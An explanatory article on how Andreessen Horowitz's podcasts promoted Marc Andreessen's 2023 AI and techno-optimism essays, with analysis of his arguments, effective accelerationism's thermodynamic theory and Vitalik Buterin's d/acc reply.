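# How Andreessen Horowitz's podcasts promoted "Why AI Will Save the World" and techno-optimism

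## The two essays and the a16z shows that carried them

Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies, including AI companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. Andreessen was already known for helping to create Mosaic, an early and influential web browser, as a student at the University of Illinois, and for co-founding Netscape. He later gained a following as an essayist, mostly for "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) and "It's Time to Build" (2020). In 2023 he wrote two essays against fear of AI and of technology generally, and a16z promoted both on its own podcasts.

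Three of those podcasts are relevant here. The main one, *The a16z Podcast*, since renamed *The a16z Show*, covers all kinds of technology. The founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, have their own programme, *The Ben & Marc Show*, with 31 episodes totalling about 40 hours. Its first episode came out on 2 August 2023, according to a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast*, after the first essay appeared. The firm's cryptocurrency arm has a separate show, which later aired a debate between two rival thinkers on how fast AI should be developed.

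### The essays and the broadcasts

In "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June 2023, Andreessen argues that AI will improve nearly everything people care about and that fears of catastrophe are mistaken. He explained why he wrote the essay in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World* (2023), with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery. Andreessen said people could hold whatever opinions they liked, but "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", and in Brussels too, and he felt he had to answer the demands for new laws. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged Congress in May to regulate AI, and that the European Union already had a draft AI law.

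"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed on 16 October. In it, Andreessen argues for what he calls techno-optimism, the view that technology and free markets are the main source of human progress and that society should speed them up. AI is only one of its subjects, and he argues against a general pessimism about technology rather than one set of proposals.

The firm's releases ran as follows.

| Date | Release | Where | Form |
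|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2023 | "Why AI Will Save the World" | a16z website | Essay, nearly 7,000 words |
| 16 June 2023 | "AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado" | *The a16z Podcast*, also YouTube | Interview, 63 minutes |
| 16 October 2023 | "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | a16z website | Essay |
| 21 October 2023 | "Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist" | *The Ben & Marc Show* | Founders answer listeners' questions, 81 minutes |
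| 25 October 2023 | "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz" | *The a16z Podcast* | Same conversation, 67 minutes |
| 1 January 2026 | Repeat of the manifesto episode | *The a16z Show* | New introduction |
| 5 January 2026 | Repeat of the Casado interview | *The a16z Show* | New description |

### How the promotion worked

For the first episode, a16z had Martin Casado, one of its general partners, interview Andreessen instead of Steph Smith, the regular host of *The a16z Podcast*. The notes to *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) promised an explanation of "why the future of AI should be decided by the free market" and of why AI will not destroy the world. The firm was not being underhand, since the notes give Casado's position there, but it advertised the episode as an argument for the essay's views rather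 than a test of them.

The manifesto episode had a more open format, with Horowitz reading out questions sent in on X (formerly Twitter) and the two founders taking turns answering. They had earlier run a live show on the audio app Clubhouse, where they answered questions submitted through Twitter. The firm modelled that show partly on a newspaper column by Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, and then released it on two of its podcast feeds.

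In the transcript StationLM published as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), four or five of the first twelve questions contain an objection. One listener worries that people will become unable to function without technology, and another asks how markets are supposed to prevent monopolies. Other questions are friendly, even flattering. Shaka Senghor, whom Horowitz introduced as a friend of both men, asks how to bring "transformative philosophies like yours" to marginalised communities. None of the twelve questions is about whether AI could cause human extinction, although AI comes up in the answers, mainly as an industry that large companies and regulators might close to newcomers.

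The format suffers more from the lack of anyone to follow up on the questions than from the choice of questions. A listener named Morten wrote that, Bell Labs aside, he had yet to see systematic progress come from private investment. Andreessen first conceded that people doing the best basic research don't know whether it will ever make money, and that public agencies have historically paid for it. He then argued that private laboratories contribute more than people think, and offered as proof that the breakthrough behind current AI came out of Google. Had Morten been there, he might have replied that Google in those years looked a good deal like the monopoly that paid for Bell Labs, but Horowitz did not raise the point.

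Published critics were treated much the same way. Horowitz opened the episode with a TechCrunch article, whose writers had no chance to reply on the show. The article had asked when Andreessen last spoke to a poor person, and Horowitz answered by citing Andreessen's upbringing in a small Wisconsin town and the expensive schools the writers had attended. Andreessen called the article an example of "luxury beliefs", meaning opinions that comfortable people can hold because others bear the consequences.

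a16z released the same recording twice within a week. *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) appeared on the founders' own show on a Saturday. By the following Wednesday, the firm had put a version 14 minutes shorter on its main podcast as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2023). The shorter version still included Horowitz's welcome to the other show, and its notes closed with the hope that listeners would "join us in this Techno-Optimist movement".

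One recording also appeared outside the firm's own feeds. In January 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Andreessen on stage at a summit organised by a16z. The firm published the conversation as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), and Cowen released the same recording on his independent podcast, Conversations with Tyler, as *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*.

a16z has also carried other podcasters' interviews with Andreessen on its own podcast pages. In May 2026 it carried Joe Rogan's, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), and a month later Michael Malice's, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026). The firm had planned something more systematic, advertising in 2025 for someone to run a network of "externally created but strategically aligned podcasts".

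On New Year's Day 2026, a16z reissued the manifesto episode, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, under the label "Perennial". It reissued the Casado interview four days later. Daily shows often rerun old episodes around the holidays, so the dates alone are weak evidence of a campaign. The rewritten descriptions are more telling. In 2023 the firm had presented the first essay as an attempt to dispel fears about risks "both real and imagined". In 2026 it dropped that phrase, and with it the admission that some of the risks are real. It now described the essay as arguing "that AI does not threaten our humanity" and that markets should shape AI's future "rather than regulation". By contrast, a16z softened the manifesto's description by removing its invitation to join a movement. Neither new description mentions any developments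 in AI in the two and a half years since the first broadcast, and in the manifesto repeat a short introduction leads straight into the old recording.

### Other people's shows

Andreessen also appeared on shows outside a16z in 2023. He discussed the first essay on Twitter Spaces with Anton Troynikov, the founder of an AI database company, and Moment of Zen released the discussion as a bonus podcast on 15 June, *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marc Andreessen* (2023) followed a week later. It runs for three and a quarter hours, and its outline lists about thirty minutes on the dangers of AI. By 10 July he had also appeared on Sam Harris's podcast, Stratechery and EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's long-running interview show.

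Harris, a writer and podcaster who takes the danger from AI seriously, pressed Andreessen harder than Andreessen's partners had, and billed the conversation as a debate (Harris, 2023, *Debating the Future of AI*). According to Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, a machine-made summary, Andreessen argued that an AI has no desires of its own and that people could always unplug a hostile one. Harris answered that general intelligence brings autonomy and goals that nobody foresaw, and that such a system could do harm without malice, just as builders kill insects under a construction site without hating them. He added that hospitals and banks may by then depend on the machines so completely that unplugging them would be a disaster. Judging by the summary, this is the exchange in which Andreessen faced the opposing argument at close to full strength, from someone who could reply.

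Thompson told his readers before the interview that he generally agreed with Andreessen, and halfway through he called himself a "bad challenger", but he still asked better questions than a16z's own format produced. At the start, he raised the suspicion that venture capitalists promote their own investments. Later, Andreessen mocked the idea of a machine that is brilliant at everything except choosing a sensible goal. Thompson wondered whether Andreessen's own picture, a machine more intelligent than people but with no will, also separated intelligence from motive. Andreessen compared the doomers' theory to Marxist false consciousness and moved on.

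Andreessen had objected that people who predict doom offer no testable hypothesis, so Thompson asked him for his own. Andreessen replied by asking whether the AI systems of the day were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor. Later Thompson asked what would change Andreessen's mind. Andreessen said it would be an AI that began to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as building its own chip factories or hiring a hitman to kill him. He was half joking, and the bar is very high, but he did name evidence that would count against his view.

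Other outside hosts began on Andreessen's side, so appearing on their shows did not guarantee a hard interview. EconTalk promoted *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* with a description of people who fear extinction as "wildly over-reacting", which is Andreessen's own view. The investor Lonsdale, in *Marc Andreessen and the Case for AI Optimism*, asked what the doomsayers get wrong. When the manifesto came out, the host of Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* said he had yet to find a word in it that he disagreed with.

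### "New Media" and the size of the audience

The firm has since hired a general partner to run this sort of promotion. TBPN Digest's *Erik Torenberg joins Andreessen Horowitz as GP to lead media strategy* (2025) reports that Torenberg, who had built his own podcast company, was hired in April 2025 to take charge of media strategy and the podcast network. He doubted that media companies make good venture investments, but he liked a16z's model, in which the programmes help the firm find companies to invest in.

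His "New Media" team set out its methods in November of that year in *What is New Media?* (Torenberg, Danco and colleagues, 2025). The team aims to help the founders of companies in which a16z invests "win the narrative battle online". It builds channels that the firm owns and raises their output until following them becomes a habit. The podcast and the newsletter both went to five issues a week. For a product launch, the team offers a "timeline takeover", releasing a video, a podcast, essays and posts together so that the company dominates social media for a day. In a February 2026 episode on the same strategy, the firm's two founders argued that offence beats defence and that individuals now count for more than corporate brands (a16z, 2026).

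All this came after the essays, and the team exists to promote start-ups, not Andreessen's opinions. But it works much as the firm did in 2023, with a long conversation on a channel the firm controls, a well-known person in front, and no editor to persuade. In a review of its first year, the team wrote that a founder who makes a launch video does not "have to ask permission to get on someone else's show".

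*New Media, One Year In*, the June 2026 review by Torenberg and colleagues, contains the only useful audience figures. It lists a million podcast downloads a month, a million followers for the firm's X account and a quarter of a million subscribers to the daily newsletter. These are the firm's own numbers for 2026, from a text that advertises its services to founders. The download figure covers the whole podcast, which at five episodes a week averages under 50,000 per episode, and less once downloads of older episodes are subtracted. It also doesn't show how many people listened to the end. No reliable audience figure exists for the Casado interview or the manifesto episode, either in 2023 or as repeats.

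## Andreessen's case against slowing AI

Andreessen set out most of his argument about AI in the June 2023 essay. He made AI part of a wider theory of economic growth in the manifesto, and added historical examples and several concessions in the episode about it. He reaches the same conclusions in the Casado interview, but his full reasoning is in the essay. The interview opens with the good news that AI is not going to kill us all, and a16z's description of the episode lists Andreessen's views that AI can amplify human potential and that fears of catastrophe are "misplaced".

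### More intelligence, better lives

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) writes that the best-supported conclusion in social science is that more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life. He lists eighteen examples, including income, health, parenting and life satisfaction. He says intelligence has also improved civilisation, because people applied it to science, medicine, energy and much else, which by his estimate raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He argues that AI can now augment human intelligence, so it should improve everything that intelligence improves.

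The last step matters most, because the research Andreessen has in mind compares people with one another. It applies to AI only if a person with an AI helper gains roughly what a more intelligent person already has. He supports this step by predicting that every child will have an "infinitely patient" tutor, every adult an assistant that is also a coach and adviser, and every scientist a collaborator. He thinks the help to leaders may matter most, because their better decisions affect everyone below them. He also expects AI to reduce deaths in war, because commanders now make terrible decisions under pressure and with little information.

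He concludes from this that developing AI and spreading it widely is a "moral obligation", which is a stronger claim than saying companies should be free to build it. If AI will do this much good, delay does harm, and anyone who wants to slow it down has to show that the danger justifies that harm.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Before he turns to particular dangers, Andreessen places the fear of AI in a long line of moral panics about new technology, from electric lighting to the internet. He grants that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. But he argues that panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate, which makes serious problems harder to deal with.

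He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it gives AI a property that things of its kind can't have. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution have primed them to, and that AI has no such history. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it wants nothing because it isn't alive. He writes that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. People can fear AI without believing that it is alive, so his argument depends on his other premise, that only living things can have goals. Harris attacked that premise on his own podcast.

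Andreessen's second argument doesn't depend on his being right about goals. He asks what testable hypothesis people who predict extinction are offering, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. He says they mostly answer that nobody can prove it won't happen. Yet some of them want to ban AI development, and when he mentions military airstrikes on data centres, he links to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction. In its strongest form, the objection places the burden of proof on people who would use force, and accept certain deaths, to prevent a disaster. They should be able to say what evidence would change their minds.

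### Speech, jobs and inequality

The second risk on the essay's list is that AI will damage society by producing hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen responds by asking who would decide what counts as harm, rather than arguing that such output is harmless. He uses "AI alignment" to mean the effort to control what AI systems say, although researchers more often mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. When people propose aligning AI with human values, he asks whose values they mean.

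His evidence is the fight over moderation on social media, which he says he watched up close. He accepts that no platform can allow everything, and cites child pornography and incitement to violence as content that nearly every society forbids. But once a system for removing the worst material exists, he argues, government agencies and activists push to widen it, and he calls the slippery slope "an inevitability". He thinks the stakes are much higher with AI, because it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and a small group that set its rules would have far more power than any social network's moderators.

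Andreessen says people who fear mass unemployment commit the lump of labour fallacy, the mistake of thinking there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Suppose software lets an accountancy firm prepare twice as many tax returns with the same staff. Each return costs less to prepare, and competition forces the firm to lower its price. Its clients spend the savings on other things, and the businesses that supply those things need workers. Some of the new jobs are in industries that did not exist before.

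Andreessen argues that wages rise too, because pay follows a worker's marginal productivity, roughly the value that one more worker adds. An accountant who gets more done is worth more, and if their employer won't pay for that, a rival will. He says demand never runs out, quoting the economist Milton Friedman that human wants are endless. He cites earlier scares over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s as evidence, and writes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

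Andreessen expects readers to object that this time is different because AI might replace all human labour. He answers by supposing that it does. Productivity would then grow faster than ever, and prices would fall almost to zero. Consumers could afford far more, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI as fast as they could to meet the new demand. If AI took those jobs as well, the cycle would repeat. He doesn't explain in the essay why entrepreneurs would keep hiring people if machines did everything better.

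*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) fills that gap with comparative advantage, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. For example, suppose an AI system can do $1,000 worth of drug research or $100 worth of bookkeeping in an hour, while a human bookkeeper does $30 worth of bookkeeping. The machine is better at both jobs, but every hour it spends on bookkeeping costs its owner $1,000 of research, so the owner does better to pay the bookkeeper. Andreessen says that in a free market this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The argument holds only if machine time stays scarce, since an owner with machine hours to spare would use them for bookkeeping too.

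He gave a different reason in a 2024 conversation with Tyler Cowen that a16z published. He said AI won't destroy all the jobs because so many require licences that doing so would be illegal. He meant this partly as a complaint, since he feared that doctors' licensing and teachers' unions would keep AI out of medicine and schools. This reason fits poorly with the essay's argument that workers gain because technology spreads freely. He still held to his conclusion in a later episode of *The a16z Show*, transcribed by StationLM, where he called the whole idea of labour displacement "100% incorrect".

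The fourth risk, inequality, follows from the third, since the owners of AI might keep all the gains. Andreessen thinks this fear repeats Karl Marx's mistake about the owners of factories. He argues that owners make the most money by selling to the largest possible market, which is everyone on Earth. His example is Tesla, Elon Musk's electric car company, which began with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper models. He writes that the same thing was already happening in AI in 2023, because Microsoft and Google let anyone use their chatbots for free, which he attributes to greed rather than generosity.

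In the manifesto he adds a figure from the economist William Nordhaus, that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and the rest goes to society. Speaking to Cowen, he also cited early studies in which average workers gained more from AI tools than highly skilled ones did. This argument is mostly about who gets to use AI, and less about who will own it. He says himself that selling cars to the mass market made Musk the richest man in the world. He accepts that inequality is a problem but blames housing, education and health care, where he thinks government does most to keep new technology out.

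### Misuse, China and the policy plan

Andreessen accepts the fifth risk, saying there is "no question" that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will find AI useful. But he thinks a ban is hopeless because AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to get. Anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, and free implementations are spreading daily. He argues that stopping it would require a world government to monitor every computer, which would leave no free society to protect.

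He offers two remedies instead. The first is existing law, which already makes it a crime to hack the Pentagon, rob a bank or make a bioweapon. He says he has not heard of a proposed misuse of AI that is legal, and if someone finds one, legislators can ban it. But prosecution usually comes after the damage, so his second remedy is to use AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks and biological threats. He suggests countering faked videos with cryptographic signatures, which would let people prove who they are and which recordings are real.

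He developed both remedies in the conversation with Cowen that a16z published in 2024. He said that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. A drug designed with AI, for instance, already needs the same approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as any other drug. He also said that a defence can be built against every threat from AI. He admitted that a cynic might call this an arms race, but he thought that countries needed better defences against ordinary missiles and hackers anyway.

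Andreessen considers the greatest danger to be that China will lead the world in AI. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling China's population, and plans to spread that approach abroad through telecoms networks, development loans and consumer apps. His answer is Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." This argument against slowing down doesn't depend on AI being safe, because even someone who worries about the technology might prefer that the United States build it before China does.

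The essay ends with a plan in five parts:

- Large AI companies should build as fast as they can, but governments should not protect them from competition.
- Start-ups should be equally free, with no government help and no protected giants in their way.
- Open-source AI, which anyone can download, use and change, should face no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence, and against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
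- The United States and its allies should use the full power of business, science and government to dominate AI worldwide.

The plan is less hostile to government than the language around it, since the last two points give the state a great deal to do. Andreessen says open source, which is also part of the plan, will put pressure on the large companies, teach students and make AI available to people with little money. He told Cowen that it also makes software safer, because more people look for flaws when the code is public. Hiding the code doesn't remove its flaws, he said, and a thief can easily get at it anyway, perhaps by hiring the cleaners to plug in a memory stick at night.

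### Baptists, bootleggers and an apocalypse cult

Andreessen thinks the case for AI is very strong, so he has to explain why so many people, some of them leading AI researchers, want to restrict it. His main explanation is an old idea in economics about "Baptists" and "bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Christians supported the ban because they believed drink was destroying society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made fortunes because the ban removed their lawful competitors.

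Andreessen sees both Baptists and bootleggers in the campaign to regulate AI. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI may be catastrophic. The bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would profit if new rules kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win through regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the established firms it is meant to control. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but by his account the big banks took control of the reform, and they are now much larger.

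Horowitz brought up the banks again on the manifesto episode and said the same thing was happening with AI and cryptocurrency. In the same exchange, Andreessen explained how he thinks regulatory capture works. A large company would be laughed at if it asked for protection for itself, so it asks the government to protect the public. Its lobbyists then help write the rules, and the officials who enforce them know the company may offer them a job later. He therefore distinguishes being pro-business, which can mean helping existing firms, from being pro-market, which means making them compete.

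The Baptists and bootleggers argument is one of the better ones in the essay, partly because it doesn't require the Baptists to be wrong. Andreessen says that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. But the argument is about what regulation tends to do, and it leaves open how dangerous AI is. He acknowledges this, writing that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives".

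He still attacks the motives of people who warn about AI. He suggests that some researchers who warn about AI while building it are boasting, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He says others, who work as AI safety experts or ethicists, are "paid to be doomers". The same reasoning would cast doubt on Andreessen's own motives, since AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

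Finally, he calls belief in AI risk a cult. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform the world, and inserts AI into it. The arrival of AI becomes the upheaval, and bans and airstrikes become the dramatic acts by which believers hope to change what happens. He thinks some of the warnings sound so extreme because the speakers have worked themselves into a frenzy, not because they have secret knowledge. The comparison might explain how a false belief spread, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. For that, he still depends on his arguments about the category error and the missing test.

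### Acceleration as a duty

Andreessen mostly answers other people's fears in the June essay, and in the manifesto he gives a general theory of why technology should move faster. He names three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that technology is the only one that can last, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He calls the combination of technology and free markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He also argues that each advance makes the next one easier, a pattern the inventor Ray Kurzweil named the Law of Accelerating Returns.

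When a listener asked about that law on the manifesto episode, Andreessen said that ideas breed much as living things do, a metaphor he credited to the economist Paul Romer. New ideas are combinations of old ones, so the more ideas there are, the more combinations are possible. Under this theory, delay does more harm, because a society that blocks an invention also loses whatever people would have built on it, and nobody can list those losses in advance.

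This leads him to accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI" will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) applied the murder charge to a pause in AI development, while a 404 Media headline applied it to regulation. Andreessen's wording is broad enough to cover both.

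The charge depends on the June essay's claim that AI carries no serious risk of catastrophe. If that claim is right, delay causes deaths and prevents none, and the only remaining question is whether blocking a cure is as bad as killing someone. Otherwise, delay may also prevent deaths, which would have to be weighed against those it causes. Andreessen doesn't weigh them in the manifesto, where "existential risk" is one of the names he gives to a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology.

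Andreessen lists deceleration among the "enemies", which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He groups it with "de-growth" and "depopulation", and describes all three as a nihilistic wish for fewer people, less energy and more suffering. This is a strange description of a researcher who wants AI delayed because it might kill people, though it may fit someone who wants a smaller economy. 404 Media traced the language to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that dismisses its opponents as "decels" and whose label Andreessen had in his Twitter name.

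### Nuclear power and the phonograph

Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. In the manifesto he blames its decline on the precautionary principle, the rule that a possibly dangerous activity should be restricted until someone shows it is safe. He says the principle's inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. On the episode Andreessen gave the deadline as 1980, and added that Nixon had also created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then prevented the plants from being built. The founders said that no new plants had been approved in forty years, although the commission licensed new reactors at an existing plant in Georgia in 2012.

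The episode explains why this happened better than the manifesto does. Andreessen and Horowitz imagined Horowitz as the new head of the commission in 1973. He would get little credit for approving a reactor that ran safely, but his life would be horrible if there were an accident. Oil and coal companies would also be promising him cleaner fuels and hinting at a job. An official in that position will refuse even safe reactors, without being stupid or corrupt. Andreessen expects fusion companies to meet the same resistance if they ever get their reactors to work.

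He argued that the harm from the decision came decades later and in places nobody was watching. Countries burned gas and coal instead, and Russia earned the oil money that helps pay for its war in Ukraine. He doesn't spell out the parallel with AI, but it is easy to draw. An AI accident would be front-page news, while nobody would report on the patients who died because a treatment arrived ten years late.

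Andreessen conceded more on the episode than the manifesto's tone suggests. Answering the first listener, he said that people have used virtually every invention for both good and bad. Fire gave early humans heat and cooked food, but it also let armies burn their enemies out of cities. He said he was not a utopian, as he had also written in the manifesto, and later said that technology and markets can't tell people what their lives are for. He disagreed with pessimists about where to start. He would support a new technology and deal with problems as they come up. He thinks people who start from the harms tend to grow angrier and end up proposing draconian policies.

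In 2026 Andreessen argued on the Latent Space podcast that AI utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace of change, because a world of eight billion people is messy, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026).

The founders spent little of the manifesto episode on AI. They discussed the warnings about it at any length only when answering the second-to-last of fourteen questions. The listener had asked how far anyone can control a technology after its release, and hadn't mentioned AI.

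Andreessen replied with a story about Thomas Edison, who invented the phonograph and, as Andreessen tells it, was sure that families would use it to listen to sermons in the evening. They listened to music instead. Jazz was an early success, and it outraged many people, some of them because it brought black musicians into white homes. Edison had not foreseen this. Andreessen said that inventors spend their days in a laboratory and have no special knowledge of politics or society. He thought the same was true of AI researchers, and that people were wrong to trust the ones who predict disaster. He told technologists to be humble about social engineering.

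The story is a fair reason not to treat an inventor's forecast as settled. But it is no reason to expect things to turn out better than the inventor predicted, since someone who can't foresee jazz may also fail to foresee a disaster. Andreessen concluded that people have always worked out the big questions about a technology as they went along. He said the alternative is to stop doing new things.

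## Effective accelerationists and Vitalik Buterin on the a16z shows

Andreessen argues for speed mostly from economics and history, while the founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, argue for it from physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google's parent company, posted as Beff Jezos, and his co-founder posted as Bayeslord. They started e/acc in 2022 with a few other anonymous Twitter users. The name is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk.

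### The argument from thermodynamics

The founders set out their theory in a July 2022 post, "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets". They begin with work by the physicist Jeremy England on how matter organises itself when it has a steady supply of energy. England uses a known relation between heat and reversibility. Suppose some matter changes from one arrangement to another and releases an amount of heat Q into its surroundings. Then

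P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that releases no heat is as likely to run backwards as forwards. If it releases ten times kT, the forward change is about 22,000 times likelier than the reverse. Matter that keeps receiving energy, as the Earth's surface does from the Sun, can therefore settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing energy and giving it off as heat. England suggested that this may help to explain how life began.

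Verdon and Bayeslord extend the idea by describing cells, brains, companies and markets as successive ways for matter to find energy and use it to grow, with AI as the next stage. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whatever helps civilisation maintain itself and expand.

They measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as its planet receives, a Type II civilisation uses the output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later added a formula for values between the types, K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10, where P is the civilisation's power use in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives about 0.73, and would need about 500 times as much to reach Type I. Andreessen wants energy use to rise 1,000-fold, which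 would take humanity just past Type I, though he doesn't mention the scale in the manifesto.

The founders conclude that a civilisation with abundant energy can deflect an asteroid, replace a failed harvest or settle other planets, while a stagnant one may die from a single shock. They also distrust central control, because evolution and markets both work by trying many things and keeping what succeeds. In their view, a regulator who allows only one approach to AI removes the variety this process needs. So they want people to build faster and stop resisting what they call the "will of the universe".

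### From physics to duty

The universe has no will, and the phrase hides the weakest step in the argument. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about how things are don't by themselves yield conclusions about what people ought to do. The fact that a wildfire releases a lot of heat quickly, for example, is not a reason to light one. Similarly, matter may tend to form structures that capture energy, but that doesn't oblige anyone to help.

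The founders' claim that nobody can stop acceleration is also a problem. If it is true, nobody needs to campaign for acceleration. If people can slow AI down, as e/acc's hostility to regulators implies, they need a reason other than physics to choose speed.

The founders' theory does contain a reply, that values are subject to selection too. On this view, societies that value growth will outnumber and outlast those that don't, so anyone who wants their values to survive has to attach them to growth. This is a better argument because it doesn't derive a duty from physics alone. It adds the premise that civilisation ought to survive, which most people accept, and leaves the factual question of whether going faster makes survival more likely.

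That question is harder for e/acc than its founders suggest. Growth protects a civilisation against outside dangers such as asteroids, but not obviously against dangers that growth itself creates. A society can gain energy for centuries and then lose everything to one invention. The selection argument doesn't rule this out, since many species that evolved have gone extinct.

The founders also write in the 2022 post that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. A galaxy of machines with no people in it could rank high on the Kardashev scale. Someone who holds this view and someone who fears human extinction may expect the same outcome from AI and disagree only about whether it would be bad.

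Andreessen's argument in "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023) depends on AI being code that people own and control, with no goals of its own. E/acc's founders see technology as part of a living process that nobody controls. The two views lead to the same policy, but they can't easily both be true, and a listener reassured by one has reason to be uneasy about the other.

### How e/acc reached a16z's audience

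Instead of footnotes, Andreessen ended the manifesto with a list of "patron saints" whose work he told readers to study. It includes two anonymous Twitter users, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, alongside Nick Land and major economists and scientists such as Adam Smith and John von Neumann. The two accounts come first only because the list is alphabetical.

Both founders had already argued their case on the podcast Moment of Zen. In *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), released on 11 March, they debated AI safety with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz. Torenberg was then running his own media company, Turpentine, and the episode's notes advertised jobs there. He didn't join a16z until April 2025, so this was not an a16z broadcast, and neither founder is known to have been a guest on the firm's own shows in 2023.

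Moment of Zen also included the other side. Later that spring it held a debate about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast called *The Cognitive Revolution*, supported the letter against two sceptics, one of them Anton Troynikov, who later discussed Andreessen's essay on the same show. Moment of Zen listed a segment on whether pausing and not pausing carry unequal risks. Andreessen leaves out a similar question when he calls deceleration a form of murder.

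Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Verdon, who then gave a long interview under his own name on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). By then he was running Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips, so he has a commercial interest in acceleration, much as Andreessen does.

The firm took up the theory on its own feed on 22 August 2025 by republishing an interview that Andreessen had given to Hermitix, a philosophy podcast hosted by James Ellis. The description of *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) lists "the thermodynamic roots of effective accelerationism" and why AI is best understood as code among the topics discussed. A critic could have examined the tension between those two ideas, but a16z aired the episode as an interview with its own co-founder.

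### Buterin's alternative

The technology industry's most substantial reply to the manifesto came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, a network for cryptocurrency and for programs that no single company runs. He had already discussed Ethereum in a16z's *Ethereum, App Coins, and Beyond* (2016) with a16z partner Chris Dixon and a co-founder of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange in which a16z had invested.

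Buterin published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that markets won't reliably push it in a good direction. He also treats AI as different from other inventions, which are tools, because it may become a new kind of mind and replace humans as the dominant species. He thinks a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone, while a world war or a pandemic would probably leave survivors.

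Buterin's alternative is d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, which means that some technologies should advance sooner than others. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He favours cleaner indoor air, early detection and better vaccines against pandemics, and more secure software and cryptography against hackers. To counter misinformation, he favours tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections that people with differing views find helpful.

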